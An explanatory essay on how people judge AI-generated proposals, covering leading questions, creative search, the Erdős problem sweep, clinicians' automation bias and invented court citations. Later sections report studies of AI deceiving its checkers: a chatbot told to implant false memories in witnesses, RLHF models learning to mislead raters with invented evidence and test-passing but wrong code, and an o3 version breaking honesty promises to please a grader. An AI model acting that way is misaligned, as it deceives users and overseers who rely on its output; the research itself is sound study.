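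Researchers showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of fifty. One group answered no questions before the memory test. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, either in a written survey, from a chatbot that followed a script, or from a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. Five of the questions contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people later reported as true.

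| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The figure in the last row comes from a chatbot that Chan and colleagues had instructed to mislead witnesses. When a witness agreed that there had been a camera by the car, the chatbot congratulated them and added that the camera had probably captured the vehicle. When another witness doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match the records, and the witness later reported having seen one. The figure therefore measures what a deliberately deceptive interviewer can do. It is still relevant to ordinary chatbots because many tend to agree with their users without any such instruction.

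The survey is better evidence of what questions do on their own. It gave no feedback and lacked the appeal of a conversation, yet it doubled the rate of false reports on the same day. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from it, so the wording of the questions probably mattered more than whether a machine asked them. The scoring was fairly generous, since any answer above the midpoint of a seven-point scale counted as a false memory. Even people who had answered no misleading questions reported more false details after a week. Perhaps the first memory test had suggested a few of these details, since it also asked about them.

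### Why a question can escape the check

Most questions take something for granted. Asking the manager when she will stop the calls assumes that she is going to stop them. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and a simple way to find it is to see what is still assumed whether the answer is yes or no. For example, a witness who answers either yes or no to "Was there a camera where the robbers dropped off the car?" accepts that the robbers dropped off a car.

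This is how a question can get past the final check. The manager knows to accept advice or turn it down, but a question calls for an answer, so she puts her effort into finding one. Because the answer is her own, she has little reason to go back and examine the assumptions behind it. She may have accepted something false without noticing that she decided anything.

Koon (2025), in *Creating "Full-Stack" Hybrid Reasoning Systems that Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence*, argues that AI should be "pre-conclusive", offering information, strategies and dialogue but leaving the conclusion to the person. A question can easily contain a conclusion, even though questions seem ideal for this role. In the privacy tool that von Davier and colleagues describe, recommendations are deliberately worded as questions. One is how the designer could encourage users to review their sharing settings regularly.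 This amounts to advice to rely on users and their settings, and a designer busy working out how to do that may never consider collecting less data.

In a subtler case, the back-pain program of Fischer and colleagues asks whether the clinician can change the patient's expectation of recovery from "no" to "yes", and adds that this would raise the expected effectiveness of surgery from about 23 to 46 per cent. The program gets the second figure by changing one entry in the patient's data and predicting again. But patients who expect to recover may also differ from the others in other ways, such as having a milder condition. If so, making a pessimistic patient more hopeful would change the entry but not the condition of the back. The clinic manager's model made much the same mistake when it treated a pattern in the records as the effect of the calls.

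Even a question that presupposes nothing false directs attention to one place and away from others. Danry and colleagues' question about the Equality Bill directs the reader's attention to the faulty leap from one bill to all government action. But the bill became the Equality Act 2010, which was still in force at the time of the experiment. A reader could answer the question correctly, reject the argument, and come away believing that Britain had repealed the law.

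### Rewriting a leading question

The question about the security camera presupposes that the robbers had a car and that they left it in front of the store, though the witness said neither. An interviewer, human or machine, can remove these presuppositions by asking open questions instead. The interviewer first asks, "How did the robbers get to the store?" and asks where the car stopped only if the witness mentions one. The interviewer asks about the camera separately, with a question such as "What did you notice on the outside of the building?" The witness can then answer "They walked" or "I didn't see them arrive" without having to contradict anyone.

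The neutral version takes longer, and a witness who did see a camera may not think to mention it. A challenging question loses more by being made neutral, because its main use is to point at a weak step. A neutral replacement for the question about the Equality Bill might be "Is this argument valid?", which is the task the participants already had. Von Davier and colleagues suspect that a bare "Why?" would have helped their users less than questions drawn from the subject, though they did not test this.

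A model that has an objection can state it openly and then ask whether the writer agrees. For example, it could write that the failure of one bill does not show that every other measure would fail. The writer loses some of the effort that *Critical Inker* tries to preserve, because they no longer have to find the fault alone, but they have a claim to examine and can reject it if it is wrong.

### Whether a chatbot can prompt a new question

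Careful wording does not settle what the model should ask about, and the historian Dan Cohen doubts that present chatbots have much to offer here. In *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, he calls them mostly answer machines, which can ask something back but work on a subject the user has chosen (Cohen, 2026). His example of a really new question is how long the coast of Britain is, which the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot asked in 1967. The length depends on the size of the ruler, because a shorter one follows more of the inlets, and Mandelbrot went on to develop fractal geometry from this puzzle. Cohen believes that a language model trained on everything written before 1966 would not have been curious about the coast.

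That is a thought experiment, and it could turn out to be wrong. Cohen has stronger support when he observes that people had posed the open mathematical problems that AI was then solving. People also posed the much more famous ones it has solved since. He cites a study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, who found that AI increases the impact of individual scientists while science as a whole concentrates on areas rich in data. A model that suggests questions might strengthen this tendency. The clinic's model had the booking records, so it would most likely have suggested questions about them, but they did not contain the deciding fact.

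Still, Mandelbrot is a very high standard. The manager needed a question that was new to her, and any competent statistician would have asked how the receptionists chose whom to call. A language model can plausibly raise that kind of standard question with someone who has never come across it.

Cohen has more ambitious uses in mind for scholars. He follows the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that new questions arise when researchers keep running into things that do not fit. He would like AI tools to show people sources that an ordinary search would miss, or to report what nobody has yet studied in a field. Reporting such a gap is itself a proposal, and it may be unsound because the tool may have overlooked a book. The scholar has to check before spending a year on the topic.

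## What unsound proposals are worth

A scholar can lose a year to an unsound proposal by working on a gap in the literature that turns out not to exist. Yet people who work on hard problems have wrong ideas all the time, and most of them would say that they could not work otherwise. An AI system that is often wrong might still be worth consulting, provided that the person catches its errors. Its worth depends on how often it is wrong and how a wrong idea affects the person who considers it.

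### Variation and selection

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the classic argument for tolerating wrong ideas. He argued that creative thought, much like natural selection, needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them and a way of preserving the ones selected. Campbell called the variation "blind" because thinkers cannot know beforehand which of their attempts will succeed, though the attempts need not be random. An experienced chemist guesses far better than a beginner because earlier trials have taught her where to look, but once she goes beyond what she knows, she cannot tell beforehand which guesses will succeed either.

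People run most of these trials in their heads. They imagine a step, compare it with what they know and drop it without acting on it. Wrong ideas are therefore a normal part of reaching a right one that nobody could have worked out directly. Later psychologists disputed how blind human guesses are, but someone still has to test even a well-aimed guess.

In Campbell's account, selection matters as much as variation. A language model can generate almost any number of variations, but producing more of them helps only if someone can tell the good ones from the bad.

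Some AI systems follow Campbell's scheme almost literally. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a report based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes one called AlphaEvolve. The user writes a problem as code and supplies a way to score solutions. AlphaEvolve then generates many candidate programs, keeps the highest scorers and derives the next generation from them. A bad candidate uses a little computing time, and nobody has to read it. This works because a program selects the candidates. But in a search for a new catalyst, the highest scorers are only leads, and a chemist still has to make and measure them.

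### Dissenters who are wrong

In Campbell's argument, wrong ideas are waste, though a good process can succeed despite them. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that wrong ideas can also do some good. In one, published with Joel Wachtler in 1983, people looked for a simple figure hidden in more complicated drawings. Some members of each group were working for the experimenters and claimed to see the figure in a drawing where it was hard to find. Participants tended to copy their answer when these members were in the majority. They seldom copied a minority, but whether it was right or wrong, they searched the other drawings more thoroughly and found the figure in places that nobody had mentioned.

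Nemeth's explanation was that people facing a majority mainly ask whether it is right, whereas a persistent minority gets them to look at the problem from more sides. An unsound proposal could have a similar effect at the clinic. The manager might find the model's advice to stop the reminder calls absurd, and then wonder why the patients who get calls miss more appointments. If she asked the receptionists how they choose whom to call, she would find the true explanation.

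But the manager asked for advice because she had no view of her own, so the model had nothing to dissent from. Nemeth's participants resisted the minority and thought harder as a result. Someone who takes a fluent answer as expert opinion may behave more like the participants who faced a majority.

Developers could instruct a model to disagree, as Sarkar proposes with the "provocateur". But Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who really held a minority view stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. A model told to object looks more like the devil's advocate, at least to a user who knows about the instruction. Nemeth studied people, so this is only an inference about AI.

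### When a first idea narrows the search

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an effect they called anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates, although the number had nothing to do with the United Nations.

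Designs can have a similar effect. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith published experiments in which designers sketched solutions to practical problems, such as a coffee cup that would not spill. Designers who first saw a faulty example tended to reproduce its features, including the faults, a tendency psychologists call design fixation. Some gave the cup features that the instructions had expressly ruled out. Those who had seen the example produced about as many sketches as those who had not, so they had no obvious sign that their search had narrowed.

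A wrong answer widened the search in Nemeth's experiment and narrowed it in Jansson and Smith's. The tasks differed in many ways, but one plausible reason is where the wrong answer came from. Nemeth's participants heard it from a few people whom the rest of the group contradicted, while Jansson and Smith's designers got it from the organisers as an example of how one might solve the problem. A language model's first proposal usually reaches the user much as that example reached the designers.

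Narrowing can also affect a whole group while each member benefits. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that writers who could get story ideas from GPT-4 produced stories that readers judged more creative, and the least creative writers gained most. Their stories also resembled one another more than stories written without help. A writer who wants one good story has little reason to object, but a research field that needs many different attempts at a problem might be worse off because it would have less variation to select from.

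Developers cannot easily remove wrong ideas without also losing original ones. According to Google DeepMind, agents tuned for caution can drift towards safe, familiar ideas, while agents tuned for originality are more likely to make mistakes. A user who wants unfamiliar ideas should therefore expect more unsound ones.

### The sweep of the Erdős problems

How much selecting the person has to do depends on how many of the proposals are sound. That number is hard to find because companies tend to publicise their successes, but Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) also counted the failures in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

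The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2023. In one week of December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems the site then listed as open. Its verifier, a language model, checks proposed solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose. Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct.

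Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the areas concerned, then went through the 212. They worked quickly and sacrificed some accuracy to produce a shortlist that the team's few specialists could manage. The specialists carefully examined the 27 remaining candidates and asked outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.

The team could not classify 12 of the answers, for instance because the question was too open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 correctly solved a different reading of the problem, often a trivially easy one.

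Only five of the 13 seemed new. In five others, Aletheia found a solution that had already been published, and in the remaining three it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. Of the five that seemed new, two solved a whole problem and three solved part of one. The team's experts thought that none of the five would amount to a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. One did lead to a paper, after mathematicians and AI systems generalised it together.

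*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, explains that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia only located and some of the 700 problems were not really open. The survey therefore treats such results case by case.

The share of answers that were flawed, 68.5 per cent, is more useful to a person making the final check, because Aletheia's own verifier had already passed those answers. A user who accepted every answer marked "potentially correct" would have been wrong about two times in three. Feng and colleagues do not report how many sound answers were among the 488 that Aletheia did not return as potentially correct, so the rate of the opposite error is unknown.

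The longest and hardest step was establishing whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem, rather than finding mistakes in the proofs. During this step the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one of Erdős's questions, though the paper's authors seem not to have noticed. In another case, Aletheia correctly solved a fairly difficult problem, and outside experts then pointed out that Erdős himself had stated it wrongly in print. A program that checks formal proofs would have caught neither issue, because the reasoning was valid. The experts had to know what Erdős meant to ask, so their check concerned what counts as a good answer.

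### What has changed since the sweep

The Erdős sweep is a year old, and the best results are now far better than anything in it. On 20 November 2026 L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found by working with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes this proof and a release by OpenAI a month earlier. OpenAI had run an internal model on about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, many of which, if correct, would be milestones in their areas.

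Selection is still needed, though. OpenAI had not verified about half of the manuscripts when it released them. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. These corrections do not give an error rate, because nobody could have read hundreds of research papers closely in that time. OpenAI released less than one manuscript for every five problems attempted, so most attempts evidently led to nothing it chose to publish.

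Academic groups now work in a similar way. *Bolzano* (2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts at open questions taken from research papers, and people must also assess its mathematical results. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, told Google DeepMind that mathematics is heading for "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

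Mathematicians can examine a proof on paper, but a proposal for an experiment often looks sound until someone runs it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that early studies found language models' ideas highly novel but often less feasible or less well grounded than those of human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such ideas in practice in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*.

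They took ideas for research on language software from an earlier study, in which experts had scored proposals without knowing whether a human researcher or an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them. The team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from their preferred topics. The AI agent had written 24 of these ideas and humans had written 19. The recruits could adjust details such as the dataset but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

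| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

As written proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. After people carried the ideas out, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, although with so few projects these differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, which is a firmer result. People working on human ideas spent about 19 hours longer on average, which may explain a little of this gap. But reviewers found that both groups had followed their ideas equally closely and written code of equal quality.

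Few of the AI ideas were unsound in the way a flawed proof is. The team had to abandon only one project because the idea was too vague. Mostly, the ideas worked less well than they had appeared to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and a current one might well propose better experiments.

The finding about the reviewers may last longer, because it depends less on the model. Experts who read the proposals could not predict which would turn out well. Scores given before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas the more exciting proposals tended to produce less exciting results. A careful reader can find some faults in a proposal, but much of the selection has to wait for the experiment.

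Google DeepMind, however, reports a case in which its AI agent Co-Scientist chose better than an expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates based on his reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on living human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted liver cell regeneration.

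This is one case, selected by the company, and success in cells is far from proof of success in patients. Still, it is a reminder that experts' own proposals are often unsound too. Peltz cares whether Co-Scientist's list contains better candidates than he would otherwise have tested, and a list with one failure in three was plainly worth having.

Another of the company's examples is less convincing evidence of time saved. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had taken most of a decade to work out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics, but had not published the answer. Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the team's own first. He recognised it at once because he already knew it was right. Without that knowledge, he would have had five plausible explanations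 and would still have needed laboratory work to find out whether any was correct. The ranking might have saved him years by showing him which to test first.

### Rates that vary from task to task

Differences of this size also appear within a single company. OpenAI publishes estimates of how often its coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the rate between August and mid-October as 79 per cent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

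The agents were also less likely to complete longer tasks. In October they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not account for all of the rise. Completing a task also differs slightly from making a sound proposal, since an agent that needed help may still have done useful work.

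A researcher who has watched an agent monitor training runs successfully for a month could easily trust it too much with serving code. Seeing a model answer one version of a question correctly can likewise lead someone to trust it too much on another version. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions in *Humanity’s First Exam* that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

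The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants. Some fall is inevitable, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time and errs at random would get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. These figures probably understate how well the models do in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

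The five models also got at least one answer right in every group. This figure matters most to someone who wants a supply of ideas. A person who can recognise the right answer can ask several times and pick it out, which is Campbell's variation and selection on a small scale. Anyone can do this with coffee mugs, but the clinic manager cannot do it with explanations of missed appointments. Having the right explanation among four replies would not help her unless she knew which it was.

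### When a wrong idea helps

Together, the experiments and success rates suggest that a wrong idea is most likely to help when the AI marks it as tentative, the person can test it easily, and it differs from what the person would have tried anyway.

A tentative label makes a person less likely to accept an idea outright. If the model says "one possible explanation is that the calls irritate people", the clinic manager still has to find out whether they do, whereas she can simply agree to "stop the calls". But if a model attaches the same cautious phrase to everything, she will learn to ignore it. Google DeepMind gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and reports how confident it is in each part of a prediction, so that researchers know when to use another method. Nobody has yet found a way to do this reliably for open-ended scientific reasoning. A label also does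 little against fixation, since some of Jansson and Smith's designers copied the example despite an explicit prohibition. A person who wants to protect their own ideas would do better to write them down before asking the model.

Some proposals take far more time and money to test than others. AlphaEvolve discards a bad program in the time it takes to run it. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so testing one idea cost about $2,700 in pay alone. A clinical trial costs far more. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, argues that ideas have become abundant while verification remains slow, expensive and different in every field. Longer proposals also take more work to check. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Co-Scientist, warns that one invented claim on page ten can invalidate a whole document, and that it may take an expert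 to notice it.

The clinic manager could test her model's proposal fairly easily. For a month, the receptionists could draw up their call list as usual, toss a coin for each patient, and call only those whose coin lands heads. If the calls help, the patients who aren't called will miss more appointments than those who are. The clinic would lose some appointments that month, but the manager would learn that the advice was wrong without having to spot the flaw in the model's argument. She would still need to see the advice as something to test.

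A proposal that repeats the person's own mistake only makes them surer of it, so it matters that proposals differ from what the person already thinks. If the manager already suspected that the calls annoyed people, the model's agreement would feel like confirmation, although it came from the same misleading records. Asking for more proposals may not help. The model could suggest shorter calls, politer calls and text messages, all based on the assumption that the calls are the problem. One suggestion that the call list might consist of unreliable patients would be more useful than all three. Even a wrong suggestion of that kind, such as that the receptionists call only new patients, would lead the manager to ask them how they choose whom to call.

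## How well people catch wrong AI output

A wrong suggestion helps the clinic manager only if she checks it. Researchers have tried to measure how well people do this, most often by giving doctors advice that was sometimes wrong, and their results differ widely. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong. In another, wrong predictions misled pathologists only about one time in ten. People can fail at any of the several parts of a check, which probably explains some of this difference.

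### The steps of a check

When the manager reads the advice to stop the reminder calls, she has to get through four steps to catch the mistake:

- Noticing that the advice needs scrutiny. A fluent answer gives her no reason to stop, and she may read it as she would read a memo from a colleague she trusts.
- Finding independent evidence, which means evidence that comes neither from the model nor from the data that misled it. If she goes back to the booking records, they will seem to confirm the advice, because the model drew it from them.
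- Comparing the evidence with the claim. A receptionist may mention over lunch that she only calls people who have missed appointments before. The manager then has the deciding fact, but she may not connect it with the advice.
- Deciding what to do. She may see the conflict and still assume that a program with two years of records knows better. She may also correct a detail and keep the conclusion.

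Experiments usually record only the decision, so when someone accepts a wrong answer, researchers have to work out from the set-up which earlier step failed.

### Measuring the two kinds of error

The false acceptance rate is the share of unsound proposals that a person accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that the person rejects. Suppose the manager receives 100 proposals and 20 of them are unsound. If she accepts 10 of the unsound ones and rejects 8 of the 80 sound ones, her false acceptance rate is 50 per cent and her false rejection rate is 10 per cent. She accepts 82 proposals, and about 12 per cent of those are unsound.

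Now suppose a better model makes only 4 unsound proposals in 100 and she checks its proposals exactly as before. About 2 per cent of the proposals she accepts will be unsound, a large improvement that comes entirely from the model.

In ordinary work nobody has a list of which proposals were unsound, so nobody can calculate these rates. An experimenter can create such a list by taking cases with known answers and planting errors in the advice for some of them, without telling participants which. Ideally, she randomly chooses who sees the altered advice. She also needs to know what people would have answered without advice, because some would have made the same mistake on their own.

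Planted errors may be more or less obvious than the errors a real system makes. They also tend to be frequent, because an experimenter has to collect enough data in a session or two. People who keep seeing wrong answers may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

### Automation bias before language models

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, even when available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a crew follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which it misses a problem because the system gave no warning. Stopping the calls would be an error of commission. The manager would make an error of omission if she asked the model to review her own plan and took the lack of objections as proof that the plan was sound.

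*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using a standard set of categories. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

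| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped these radiologists catch wrong suggestions, but not enough. They had the image to check against, so either they did not look at it closely once they had a suggestion, or they looked and accepted the suggestion over their own reading.

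The drop somewhat exaggerates the harm, because right suggestions presumably helped some readers rate correctly. Their performance without any suggestion would be a fairer baseline. The same caveat applies to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which clinicians diagnosed correctly 62.5 per cent of the time when a decision-support program was right and 40.0 per cent when it was wrong. Their confidence did not vary with the program's accuracy, so they had little sense of which cases to recheck.

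### Doctors with wrong advice from a chatbot

Language models could plausibly make automation bias worse, because their prose can sound more confident than the answer warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly, but researchers have tested whether doctors catch a language model's errors.

The most direct test is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult both conventional sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version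 in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

Three physicians, who did not know which group each doctor was in, scored the answers on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the recommended next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The group given sound advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the other group. Only three of the six recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, so the loss on those three was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest.

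Consulting the chatbot was optional, and about 70 per cent of the participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training had not protected them, although we cannot tell from the trial whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

The trial also had no group without AI advice. Even a doctor who caught every planted error would have lacked the good advice that the other group received on those patients. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from missing that advice rather than from accepting the errors.

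Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording each doctor's own answer before showing them the AI's. They also used a model's real errors instead of planted ones. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, a program that has a language model search medical texts and cite them. The doctors judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

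The doctors gave more correct answers with CORA than without it. Chanda and colleagues also looked separately at the cases where the advice could have changed the outcome. When the doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases, so the false rejection rate was 36 per cent. When the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases, a false acceptance rate of 35 per cent. The false rejection rate would be lower if it included the easy cases where the doctor and CORA were both right.

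These doctors did not simply defer to the machine. Their decisions depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one source supported the answer:

| What the doctor did | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

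Looking for support in the sources is sensible, because CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most of the doctors saw support and on 66 per cent of the others. This check failed when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. In those cases the doctors had noticed that the answer needed checking and had read the evidence, so they probably went wrong when comparing the two. The evidence was also not fully independent, because CORA had chosen it.

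The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the sources after seeing the answer, so those already convinced by it may have rated its sources generously. A high rating would then partly reflect a doctor's change of mind rather than explain it.

### What users think a model knows

Before people can look for evidence, they need some idea of which answers to doubt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell this from the text alone. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, most of which required specialist knowledge, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

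Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people trusted right answers more than wrong ones using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and telling them apart perfectly would score 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities the models computed for their own answers, which users do not normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore contained information about their likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

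Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who read a long explanation scored 0.54, and those who read only the answer and a short statement of how sure the model was scored 0.57, which is not a meaningful difference. This suggests that careful reading is not a reliable way to catch errors. Extra reasoning makes a wrong answer look better supported, and a reader who does not know the subject has no way to discount that reasoning.

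The participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, with the model's answer in view. They agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right 39 per cent of the time. They had noticed something to doubt but lacked the knowledge to choose better answers, so overruling the model slightly lowered their score.

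Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only about half to two thirds of the time. The models are also old, and people now see far fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones are not necessarily easier to recognise.

An obvious response is to show users the model's own confidence. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of an explanation matched that confidence, but the signal is imperfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews later studies and finds that such signals mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on the same measure for realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5 per cent. A user who strictly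 followed such warnings would accept fewer wrong answers but reject a great many correct ones.

### How training on approval can hide errors

Training itself may make wrong answers harder to catch. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards whatever human raters approve of. If raters cannot see the flaw in a convincing wrong answer, it gets the same reward as a right one. Making an error harder to see can therefore raise an answer's score even though the answer is still wrong.

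In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people catch wrong output from two small models of the time. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the models' output from before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

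Training the model raised people's approval of its output by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the output was correct. People also accepted wrong output much more often. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65 per cent afterwards. For programs, the rate rose by 18 points. After training, readers in that version of the reading task misjudged 58.5 per cent of the answers, which is worse than guessing, since each question had only two possible answers.

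Some of the trained model's arguments cited invented evidence or only the evidence that supported the answer. Others contained subtle fallacies about cause and effect, like the advice about the reminder calls. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. They could pass every test the students wrote and still be partly wrong.

Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and it learned to pass simple tests. Stricter tests would make it harder for a model to succeed this way. The time limit also mattered, since nobody can read several thousand words in three minutes. The experiment shows how hurried checks can shape a model, and people who checked carefully would probably have caught more errors.

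Developers now also rely heavily on automatic graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version further on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave the copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

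A late version of the model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 per cent. The model's behaviour apparently came to depend more on what it had learned about the grader as training went on.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about false acceptance, because no person checked anything in it and the versions tested were not the product that OpenAI released. But a model whose behaviour follows the grader will tend to produce sound work only where the grader can tell sound work from unsound. When the grader is a person, that depends on how well the person checks.

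### Invented citations in court

Courts keep receiving filings that cite cases a language model invented, even though a lawyer can check that a case exists by searching for its name in a legal database. This is about as easy as a professional check can be. Lawyers also have a duty to verify what they file, and a judge may punish them publicly if they don't.

The problem became widely known in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*. A federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected court decisions about such material in a public database, and had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

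The number of cases Charlotin records seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, people are accepting fewer invented cases mainly because they encounter fewer, so the fall is little evidence that they have started to check.

The counts for recent quarters may also still rise. Those four figures leave 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 at the end of December 2025. More than 200 older cases were apparently added to the database after that, and cases from this autumn could also be added late.

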